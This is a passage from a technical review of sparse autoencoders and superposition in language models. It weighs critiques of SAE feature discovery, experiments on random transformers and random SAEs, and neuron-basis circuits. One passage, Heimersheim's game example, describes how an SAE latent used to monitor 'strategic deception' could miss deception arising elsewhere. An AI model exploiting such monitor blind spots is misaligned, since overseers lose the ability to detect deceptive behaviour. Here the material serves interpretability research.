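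Bushnaq answered that people may call the attributes base units, but circuits would still single out certain mixtures of them, and a description in attributes alone would hide those circuits. By the same reasoning, one could call neurons the base units, since every feature is a combination of neurons, but that is the description researchers were trying to replace. He also replied that the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding "tiny" to "elephant", with interference of around 1/√50, or 0.14. To address the missing label, he changed the example so that the animals occupy a hundred dimensions, fifty for the attributes and fifty in which each animal has a random direction. Each animal then has a component separate from its attributes, but he expects the same problem because the circuits still read overlapping content in different ways. He said of the Scrabble experiment that further training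 could slightly shift an elephant direction in an ordinary model too.

The two sides partly disagree about what a feature is. If a feature is something that can vary independently of everything else, only the attributes in the original example qualify. If it is a property that the model represents and uses, both kinds of candidate in the example qualify, and no dictionary can list every feature with its correct value. Bushnaq's counterexample shows that an inference can fail, but he hasn't shown that it fails in a real model, though he suspects that such cases are common. He guesses that most features are linear, but that they aren't all one-dimensional and don't form a dictionary. He would start from the weights, break the computation into simple circuits, and infer the features from the directions that these circuits read from and write to.

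His example doesn't fully satisfy premise 3, because every animal has a value for most attributes. He points out that the attributes could still be sparse across all text if the model seldom uses this part of activation space. The problem can't arise in the toy model, because each feature is a separate input, so none is a mixture of the others, and h = Wx defines the activation as their sum.

### The strong feature hypothesis

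The first four premises could all be true of a model that nobody can understand. The case also assumes that each of the model's directions stands for one thing that people can interpret in isolation. Lewis Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind when he wrote the essay, which presents his own views.

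Smith's counterexample is a loop counter. A program that applies an operation several times needs a variable to keep track of the repetitions. A model could represent such a counter as a direction, add it to its other features and use it rarely, as premises 1 to 4 require. The counter would have an exact function, but it would correspond to nothing in the input or output. The passages that activate it might have nothing visible in common, and understanding it would require understanding the surrounding procedure. It would probably fail automated interpretability scoring. Smith argues that researchers therefore already rely on premise 5 when they rank latents by how easily people or language models can describe the text that activates them.

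A single meaning is also hard to define. "Dog" covers many breeds, and it isn't obvious whether "greyhound" is a simpler concept than "dog" or a more complicated one. Meaning can also depend on context within the model. When Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific, but he doesn't think this makes "noun number" the wrong description of what they do in that circuit.

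Little of premise 5 comes from the toy model, whose features are numbers with no meaning. The premise is closer to an ideal described at the start of the toy-model paper, where Elhage and colleagues say it "would be very convenient" if each neuron in an image classifier responded to one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout.

Smith also distinguishes a weak and a strong version of premise 1, the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, some or many of the features that a network uses are represented as directions, while in the strong version, all or the vast majority are. The strong version and the monosemanticity assumption together make up what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, which implies that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely.

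Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong version speculative, because the usual evidence bears mainly on the weak one. Each readable latent that changes the model's behaviour is an example of a feature with a direction. But a model that did half of its work in some other way could yield ten thousand such examples, and an SAE would present the other half as directions too or leave it in the reconstruction error. He warns against assuming that the cases that fit a theory are typical.

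He illustrates what the other half might look like with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit knowledge, like a number in a spreadsheet cell, and tacit knowledge, where a system behaves as if it followed a rule that no part of it represents. A network can make legal knight moves through a collection of circuits and shortcuts without a feature for how knights move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose one move over another because a search through many positions gave it a higher value. The decision is then explicit, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole.

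Tacit knowledge also weakens a common argument for larger dictionaries. Language models can recall facts for which no one has found a latent, so some researchers infer that a great many features are still missing. That follows only if a model needs a feature for everything it knows. The plan to make a model safe by listing and checking all its features relies on the same assumption, so it depends on the strong hypothesis, while looking for one particular worrying feature requires only the weak one.

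Smith isn't sure that anyone holds the strong hypothesis in full. He thinks that research plans often imply it, and that people can rely on a view they wouldn't defend if someone spelled it out. Most commenters on the essay agreed with him, and some went further. One saw no way to distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that doesn't fit the hypothesis's format would count against it, and gave research on multi-dimensional features as an example. Another commenter asked whether MLP blocks, being nonlinear, were already such a structure. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation. He said the field should have been more suspicious of the idea, introduced in the toy-model paper, that MLP blocks can be explained as approximate operations on linear features, with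 the rest behaving like noise.

The comments also include an argument for directions, which is that a model needs a boundary in activation space to make a decision, and a flat boundary has exactly one direction perpendicular to it. Smith gave more weight to the fact that people keep finding linear features that work. A few readers doubted even his claim that the weak hypothesis is well supported, and he conceded that the evidence shows only that some things have directions, which is less than "some or many features". In a later review of the essay, he wrote that its title should have said that the strong hypothesis is wrong. By then he thought that the field had largely moved away from it and that SAEs were useful mostly as exploratory tools.

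### What the training objective prefers

Premises 1 to 5 are about the model. Premise 6, which connects them to the SAE, is that minimising reconstruction error while keeping the code sparse should lead to the model's true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this premise fundamental to the method.

Smith gives an example of how this can fail in a model that meets all the other conditions. The model has six features, three for colours and three for shapes, and every input is a single coloured shape. The correct dictionary has six directions, but an SAE with room for more could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input exactly. If the six directions are at right angles and each active feature has strength 1, the correct dictionary needs two latents per input, with a total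 value of 2. The other needs only one, which points halfway between the colour and the shape and has a value of √2, or about 1.41. The nine combinations therefore score better on the SAE's training objective, and each would have a perfectly clear label. Shi and colleagues describe the same incentive in general terms. In the extreme case, which Smith credits to Leo Gao of OpenAI, a dictionary could have one latent for every data point.

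More data wouldn't fix this, because the preference comes from the objective. The data also impose a separate limit. If two features always occur together, no objective based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that an SAE should not be understood as revealing "the" unique feature basis.

The basic toy model does not support premise 6, since the researchers knew the features from the start and didn't need an SAE to find them. Its features also vary independently, so no combination of them is common enough to warrant its own latent. The best support comes from sparse coding theory, in which features can be recovered under certain conditions on their directions, their sparsity and the recovery method. No one has shown that language models meet those conditions, and results from trained SAEs suggest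 that dictionary size and random seed affect what they find.

### *Open Problems* on the theoretical foundations

The most authoritative assessment of these assumptions is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which collects the views of about thirty researchers, including some who worked on SAEs or the ideas behind them. Lee Sharkey also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, Joshua Batson worked on "Towards Monosemanticity", and Martin Wattenberg worked on "Toy Models of Superposition". Bushnaq is a contributor too. The review notes that its views aren't necessarily those of every contributor, so one can't assume that the people who developed SAEs agree with every criticism in it.

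Sharkey and colleagues call sparse dictionary learning the most popular family of unsupervised methods for taking networks apart, but they write that current decomposition methods "lack solid theoretical foundations". The main gap is that researchers have no satisfactory formal definition of the features these methods are supposed to find. Sharkey and colleagues also consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". If it is only useful, there may be better ways to divide a network into parts.

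Sharkey and colleagues discuss several of the six premises separately in their review. On linearity, they accept Smith's distinction between a weak version, which linear probes, steering and SAEs support, and a strong version, which some studies have shown is false for some models. They also report that researchers have refuted an earlier definition of the linear representation hypothesis that required features to be one-dimensional. On sparsity, they warn that a sparser code isn't necessarily more interpretable, and that the two stop being linked if training pushes too hard for sparsity. They add that latents depend on the data used to train the SAE. For example, SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them. They call this dependence undesirable in a method that people hoped would find the fundamental units of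 computation.

A list of directions also leaves out how the directions are arranged, and features' positions relative to each other seem to reflect meaning and function. According to the review, a list may be enough if only nearby features affect one another, but the omission is a serious problem if understanding a network requires the whole arrangement. In either case, SAEs describe the activations entering and leaving the network's mechanisms and leave the mechanisms themselves for later analysis.

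The review still does not recommend giving up on SAEs. It observes that even confused concepts can be useful in practice and that interpretability can make progress before its foundations are settled. In 2026, Greenspan and colleagues still described "feature" as underdefined and said that researchers usually give ad hoc justifications for treating dictionary directions as single-meaning units. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), it remains unclear whether linear representation and superposition accurately describe how networks represent information, and finding out will first require tools that can separate what an SAE imposes from what is present in the network.

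## Does the evidence assume what it is meant to show?

Most of the evidence for sparse features in language models comes from SAEs, which researchers designed on the assumption that such features exist. Critics therefore suspect the argument is circular. They make three versions of this charge, about how a feature is defined, what the SAE is trained to do and how its latents are scored.

A test is strictly circular if its result was certain in advance. If the result could have been different, the test may still be weak evidence, because the same result may be nearly as likely when the conclusion is false. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks it 50% likely that an SAE's latents match a model's features, and the SAE then passes a test. If every SAE passes, the probability should stay at 50%. If 95% of matching SAEs pass and 90% of non-matching SAEs do too, it rises to 51%. If only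 10% of non-matching SAEs pass, it rises to 90%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the pass rate for non-matching SAEs, which researchers can estimate by running controls whose latents can't match anything a model has learned.

### Definition, objective and evaluation

The evidence is circular if "feature" means whatever an SAE finds. SAEs would then find features in every network, even one that has learned nothing, and no experiment could refute the claim that they do. But proponents don't need this definition. Elhage and colleagues provisionally defined features as whatever a larger network would dedicate neurons to, which makes no reference to SAEs. The argument becomes circular again when someone changes the meaning partway through, for example by showing that an SAE's dictionary has an entry for deception and concluding that the model has a feature for it. Stefan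 Heimersheim, in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …*, doesn't object to using latents as tools for describing and steering activations, but he wants extra evidence when researchers claim that the model itself understands the world in those units.

The second version concerns sparsity. SAE training favours sparse codes, and in a TopK SAE the researcher sets the limit directly. With k = 32, every activation gets a code with at most 32 active latents, even if the activation is made of random numbers. Citing that sparsity as evidence that the model's features are sparse is strictly circular. Greenspan and colleagues make a related distinction between the level of detail at which a network has learned structure and the level that an analysis tool imposes. They count an SAE's sparsity and dictionary size among the things the tool imposes.

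Training doesn't guarantee an accurate reconstruction, though. Structureless noise is hard to rebuild from a few directions, so a low error with few active latents is evidence that the activations have structure. It is weaker evidence about the model, because that structure could have come from somewhere else.

The third version is about labels, which researchers write from a latent's top passages and then score against its activity. Using the same passages for both steps would be almost circular, since a clever enough judge can find something in common among any fifteen passages. Standard tests avoid strict circularity by using new passages, and labels can fail them, as the one that scored −0.11 did. A good score is still weaker evidence than it seems, because the new passages are the same kind of text as the old ones and the test doesn't measure what the model does with the latent. An accurate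 label for a latent that tracked some regularity in English would pass whether or not the model used that regularity. Researchers also choose between dictionaries partly by how interpretable the latents look, as Bricken and colleagues did, which makes it less surprising that published latents look interpretable.

### Structure in the text or in the network

A participant in a forum debate about SAEs imagined a transformer that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers and have no variable for giraffes. If someone set the numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the model would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

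An SAE trained on the later layers would probably still learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because people ask for giraffes and elephants. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". These labels would be accurate, but explaining how the model draws would require the fifty numbers. Some circuits in Bushnaq's elephant example did read the animal directions, but no circuits do here, and the animal categories come only from the requests.

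The same participant gave a smaller example with two variables, "tree" (how tree-like something is) and "size". A fir is high on both, a house is large but not tree-like, and a bush is small and moderately tree-like. An SAE might learn latents for "fir", "house" and "bush", and a larger SAE might separate two kinds of berry bush that differ in size. The activation contains enough information to tell that a bush is in the picture, but the model never computes with "bush". The participant argued that good variables combine freely, like temperature and volume in physics, so a few can describe many situations. Such variables are often all active at once, but an SAE looks for variables that are rarely active together.

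Another participant replied that language models differ from the animal-drawing network because they do a huge number of jobs, roughly one at a time. A model that gave every variable of every job its own dimension would need far more dimensions than it has, and most would be wasted on impossible combinations, such as an animal's height with the mood of a Latin verb and the state of a Rust program. The model can instead reuse dimensions between jobs. Each job's variables are then sparse across all text, even if they are all active during that job. Training also pushes a dictionary of limited size toward learning the fifty numbers in this case, because a thousand animal latents would leave less room for other jobs.

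The case needs a reason to expect sparsity that doesn't depend on SAEs, and this reply gives one. But the reply holds only if the dictionary is small enough to discourage animal latents, and no one knows how small that is for a real model.

A third participant expected that most of what SAEs find would be structure the model had learned. Training models to predict text should lead them to form concepts around the correlations in that text. SAEs also do better with directions that combine, since latents for y and z can cover activation clusters at y, z and y + z. These are reasons to expect that many latents match features, but they don't provide a way to tell which ones do.

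Heimersheim proposed a test of whether SAE latents are real features of the model. In the toy model of superposition, researchers can find the features by looking at the weights, because training has adjusted the weights to those particular directions. He wants real features to have the same property. In his test, a researcher gets five SAE latents and five invented directions with similar properties, and has to say which are which. The researcher can use the model and a single prompt, but not the dataset.

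Heimersheim's first example is a language model whose training text includes no Wikipedia articles. An SAE trained on that model's activations for text that does include Wikipedia would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to set aside a direction for that format. Heimersheim objects to latents that exist only because a concept is common in the SAE's training text, but he doesn't mind if an SAE misses a feature because that text lacks the concept. Training the SAE on the model's own training data would not solve the problem, because a model does not necessarily use every concept that is common in its data.

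His second example shows why the difference matters for safety. An SAE trained on a model that plays the board game Risk and the computer game Civilization might learn a latent that matches "strategic deception" in those games. But the model might actually use a broader feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in these two games might just happen to lie in one direction. A monitor based on the latent would then miss deception elsewhere that came from the broader feature.

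Heimersheim had some reason to think the test is possible. Theoretical work suggests that a network computing in superposition should correct small errors around its feature directions, and so treat those directions differently from arbitrary ones. Experiments had also found that SAE latents affect a model's output in unusual ways. But he wasn't sure these effects would distinguish latents from an arbitrary way of dividing up the same activation.

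### SAEs on transformers with random weights

Researchers can separate the effects of text and learning more directly by running the same text through a transformer with randomised weights. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 by scrambling the weights of a one-layer transformer, and a participant in the forum debate reported a similar experiment with the MLP layers of Pythia-70M. He and his collaborators found that, with the weights randomised, most latents were active on more than 10% of tokens and had no obvious pattern. The most interesting ones responded to a single token, such as "man". When the researchers randomised everything except the token embeddings, which encode tokens as they enter the residual stream, a few latents responded to groups such as "make", "makes" and "making". People reading examples could easily see the difference from the trained model.

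Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and used automated scores. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE saw 100 million tokens, had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, and kept 32 of them active. The researchers compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
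- the model as it was before any training
- a model with random numbers in every weight matrix, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights
- a model with random numbers everywhere except in the token embeddings and the final output matrix
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that no word has a consistent encoding

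For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents and then judged which tokens activate each one, a test called fuzzing. The scores for the random models were far closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. Changing the dictionary size and the number of active latents on Pythia-160M did not change this pattern. In the largest model, the trained version's interpretability scores seemed to worsen in the later layers.

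The control shows that latents can fail the test. They failed when a trained model was given input with no consistent words, but did well when an untrained model was given real text. A high score therefore shows mainly that structure in the text is still present at that layer.

Heap and colleagues explain how it could survive with a short calculation. Suppose that a token's embedding is already a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of the token's properties and each column of D is the direction for one property. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

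Wx = (WD)z

The list z is the same as before, and only the directions have changed. An SAE could in principle recover z from the new activations, even though the layer has learned nothing about the properties in z. A network with no learned features can therefore have activations that are sparse sums of directions.

The calculation also weakens another piece of evidence from the forum. One participant recalled that dictionaries for a trained model and for a randomised one had a similarity below 0.3. Such a low similarity would be expected even if both SAEs had found exactly the same properties, because models with different weights represent the same property in different directions.

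Random networks may also create sparsity that their input lacks. Heap and colleagues generated one dataset from sparse features and another from Gaussian noise, then passed both through a small random MLP. SAEs needed much less activity to encode the sparse-feature data than to encode the noise equally well, but this difference was small when they encoded the MLP's outputs instead of its inputs. A good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction may therefore come partly from the architecture. The researchers did not determine whether the results for language models are explained more by structure preserved from the input or by structure the network adds.

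They did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity over the vocabulary, which shows how many tokens the latent responds to. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. But the result fits what people saw when they read the examples in the earlier experiments. Single-token latents are easy to describe, so they can raise a random model's average score to that of a trained one.

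The paper's claim narrowed between versions. The first version, titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later, retitled version attributes the problem to the metrics and says SAEs may still learn "meaningful computational features" from trained models. It also cites studies of a chess model and a one-layer transformer in which SAEs did better on trained networks than on random ones. The narrower claim fits the evidence better. The experiment shows that a high average interpretability score is almost as likely without learned features as with them, so a high score is weak evidence that a model has learned features. The experiment doesn't show that the latents of trained models are artefacts.

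### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the SAE instead of the model, but it first tests SAEs on synthetic data. The researchers made activations from known features, each active independently of the others, and gave the SAEs settings that matched the data. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered many more. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong directions, although TopK's success shows that an SAE could have recovered many of the right ones.

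For the second experiment, the researchers used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random kinds:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent's direction is random and stays fixed, while the encoder learns when to activate each latent.
- In the frozen encoder, the rule for when a latent is active is random and fixed, and the SAE learns only the directions.
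- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The researchers included the soft-frozen decoder because the directions in an ordinary SAE had hardly moved from their random starting points by the time improvement in reconstruction slowed.

These are the results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active per token:

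| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns show how accurately a simple classifier can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from the one or five latents that best track it. Guessing would give 0.5. In the editing test, researchers copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

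On automated interpretability, fully trained latents scored 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88. Guessing would again score 0.5. Some soft-frozen and frozen-encoder latents had labels as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". However, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, so random activation rules produced far fewer readable latents.

Random parts do surprisingly well at probing, which the researchers attribute mainly to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track any given concept by chance. The editing test may be easy to pass for a similar reason. It trains a selector to pick which latents to copy, and a large set of random directions may contain a combination that works.

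The paper's abstract compares random SAEs with trained ones on interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90), probing (0.69 vs. 0.72) and editing (0.73 vs. 0.72). This comparison makes the random SAEs look stronger than they are, because it takes their scores from different baselines. In the table, the best random score for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the best for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE in every column. The frozen decoder's directions also aren't entirely arbitrary, since the researchers drew them to match the overall spread of the real activations.

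The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. The researchers calculate that the chance that any of its 73,728 latents can point exactly along a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so the soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about where the features are. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine with the random start from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible cosine with a feature to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Very little learning is therefore enough for these tests, but the decoder can still learn something about the features.

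Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than partly random ones in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and SAE designs. They were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20. With only three training runs per condition, a difference that isn't significant could still be real. The editing test didn't work at layer 19 of Gemma, so the tie there isn't evidence that the two kinds of SAE edit equally well. Every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 at that layer, and an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others alone.

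This paper's conclusion has also softened. An earlier abstract concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract for the ICML conference concludes instead that current metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features", and the paper describes its findings as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Trained SAEs are usually better than random ones, but an SAE whose directions are mostly random can easily reach many of the scores that researchers had treated as signs of success.

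Heimersheim (stefanhex) got results roughly as good as those of basic SAEs without using an SAE. He simplified activations with PCA and sorted them into clusters. On a quick look, each cluster also seemed to have a single meaning. Yet nobody claims that such clusters are the units in which a model computes.

### Measuring superposition with an SAE

Some researchers use SAEs to measure superposition itself, and the measurement then depends on the assumption that SAEs find features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each latent's share p of the total latent activity over many inputs. They then compute

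F = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p

F equals the number of latents if all are equally active and is lower if a few dominate. The researchers treat F as the number of features in effective use and divide it by the number of neurons. A result above 1 means superposition.

In Smith's coloured shapes example, the six features fit into six dimensions without superposition. An SAE that learns their directions gives F = 6 and the correct result, 1. But the SAE's objective favours the nine combinations, such as "red circle". If all nine are equally common, F is 9 and the result is 1.5, so the measure indicates superposition in a model that has none.

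The measure isn't strictly circular, because it can come out at 1 or below, as it did for networks trained on simple algorithms. In toy models, it correlates at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition, but for real models such as Pythia-70M there is no list of features to check it against. Bereska and colleagues state the condition openly: "If networks truly employ superposition, SAEs should recover the underlying features". They support it with evidence that changing latents changes a model's behaviour. Even if the condition holds, a high result isn't independent evidence for superposition, because the method's count is justified only if superposition is assumed.

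### Predictions that SAE training does not guarantee

Proponents can reply that starting from an assumption is normal in science. Researchers posit something they can't observe directly, work out what else should be true if it exists, and check. If the predictions hold and no rival theory explains them as well, they have good reason to believe in it. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. By this standard it was legitimate to assume sparse features and build SAEs to look for them. What matters is whether the predictions could have failed, and whether one would also expect them if latents merely reflected structure in the text or the SAE's own objective. Several predictions would meet that standard:

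- SAEs should find latents in a trained model that they don't find in a randomised one, especially in later layers. The entropy results support this, but they measure only how many tokens a latent responds to.
- Fully trained SAEs should beat partly random ones by a wide margin. So far they do so reliably only on reconstruction.
- SAEs trained on different texts, from different random starting points, should learn many of the same directions, and more of them than SAEs trained on a randomised model do.
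- Someone with the model but not the dataset should be able to pick out latents from among invented directions, as in Heimersheim's test.
- Latents should persist as dictionaries grow, and they should predict the effects of interventions that nobody used to choose them.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the most systematic attempt to work this way in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate the linear representation hypothesis, with sparse features whose strengths can be recovered from the activation, and derive consequences from it. They acknowledge that it is a postulate, and even remark that one could count the strength of its consequences against it. One prediction is that SAEs trained on different data should share the features common to both datasets. The other two are about dictionary size.

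They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They split their datasets in two ways, first by whether they were built from Wikipedia and then at random, and trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on each part. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one SAE matched a direction in another with a cosine of at least 0.7. Chance can't explain this, since random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. For PCA directions, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

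SAE training doesn't guarantee such agreement. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares every agreement score between SAEs with the score that random dictionaries would get. When computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to plateau while agreement between SAEs trained from different random seeds is still within 1.5% of the random level. The overlap that Peng and colleagues found is therefore a success for their theory.

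The agreement between SAEs trained on different datasets doesn't yet answer the results with random transformers, because we would expect much the same agreement if latents reflected the text. Texts from different sources share many words and topics, and a fixed network gives the same input the same activation whichever dataset it comes from. PCA is not a strong control for this, since its directions depend on the variation in a whole dataset and can change a lot when the mix of texts changes. A stronger test would be to train the same pairs of SAEs on an embedding model with random weights. If their directions overlapped just as much, the agreement would come from the text, but much less overlap would be evidence of something the model had learned.

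## Do networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons?

Researchers can examine neurons without training an SAE, so neurons provide evidence about superposition that doesn't depend on the disputed method. The hypothesis itself came from studying neurons such as one in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition seemed the best explanation for them. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic reported that neurons in modern models are much more readable than that, and if they are right, far less of what neurons do needs to be explained by superposition.

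### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer represents more linear features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. But there are at least three ways a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things even when the layer has enough neurons for every feature, so finding such a neuron doesn't show that the layer has more features than neurons.

The features may fail to line up with the neurons, as in the earlier example of two rotated features. Sometimes a network has a good reason for this. An MLP block has no direct way to multiply two numbers x and y, but its neurons can approximate squares, and

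xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1) / 4 = 6. A neuron that helps to compute (x + y)² is strongly active when either x or y is large, so it seems to serve two unrelated purposes, even though the layer represents only two quantities. One could also say that x + y is the real feature and that people don't think in those terms.

A network may also encode concepts nonlinearly. Suppose a neuron's value, a, is 1 for Korean text and 2 for HTTP requests. A later layer can detect HTTP requests with ReLU(a − 1) and Korean with ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 1). The neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, but they have the same direction and differ only in strength, so this isn't superposition in the sense of the toy model.

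The layer may instead have memorised something with a compact code. To store a birthday for each of 1,024 people, a network could give every person a ten-digit binary number and use one neuron per digit. Each neuron would be active for 512 people who have nothing in common. Ten yes-or-no values, about half of them active at once, describe this layer more simply than 1,024 features, one for each combination. Training probably rarely produces a code this neat.

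The older image model AlexNet may be a real example of the first kind. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares its neurons with the principal components of its activations and finds the components both more complete and easier to understand. PCA rotates the axes, so any readability it adds can be explained without superposition.

Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition. Readable neurons would be stronger evidence against it, at least in the layer where researchers find them, because superposition requires features to share neurons.

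### Small circuits made of neurons

Researchers can compare neurons with latents by counting how many of each it takes to explain a behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The team estimated how much each neuron or latent contributes to this preference, kept those that contributed most as a circuit and set all others to their average values.

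Researchers use two numbers to measure how good a circuit is. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains when only the circuit works normally. Completeness is the share that remains when everything except the circuit works normally, so a good circuit has a low completeness, despite the name. Suppose the whole model favours the right verb by 5 points, the circuit alone by 4.9 and the rest alone by 0.1, and the model has no preference when every unit is set to its average. The circuit then has a faithfulness of 4.9/5, or 0.98, and a completeness of 0.1/5, or 0.02.

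About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents for two reasons. First, they used the numbers in the MLP block's output, which is as wide as the residual stream, instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of these output numbers. Second, they estimated each unit's contribution with a noisier method. Neurons still did somewhat worse than latents with that method, but a newer one, RelP, closed the gap. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations around the given input.

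Neurons also capture the whole activation, because they are the model's own parts. An SAE misses some of it, and the benchmark lets researchers include the missing part in a circuit as an extra unit.

The team also found interpretable neurons in a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. The model used small sets of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

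These results undercut the argument that researchers need latents to find small circuits. They are weaker evidence on whether a neuron has a single meaning, because a circuit shows what a neuron does on one task, and the same neuron could do something unrelated on other text.

### The car, the dogs and the retrained InceptionV1

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that networks don't pack unrelated concepts together and that researchers misread the evidence that convinced them otherwise. He is revising his own earlier views, since he helped find the best-known example of superposition and started the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2's neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable.

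The example comes from InceptionV1, where Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 that a car feature seemed to spread, in the next layer, across a set of neurons for dogs. They thought this saved space. Car and dog features seldom interfere with each other, so the network could store the car feature in the dog neurons, and later neurons could read it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and he attributes the pattern to ordinary generalization and composition. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one. His account removes a famous piece of evidence for superposition, though a single circuit could never have shown how common superposition is.

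Cammarata's retrained version of the model is better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons can't explain why the original's were hard to interpret, because the new model has no more of them.

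That layer, however, has 1,024 neurons in a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, so it was never very short of space. Cammarata's smaller models are a harder test. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and superposition predicts that the small ones put more unrelated things into each neuron. According to him, the small models' neurons cover broader categories instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has separate neurons for particular kinds.

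In the toy model of superposition, features vary independently, so none is a broader version of another, and a network that runs out of room can only drop features or overlap them. Real concepts are related to one another, so a network can also merge similar ones.

Language models do have neurons that look mixed. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron continues to detect what it first detected and begins to detect related things as training proceeds. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. To someone who saw only the finished neuron, the letters and the phrase would seem unrelated. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 design and tracked the least readable neurons he could find, they too had expanded to related features.

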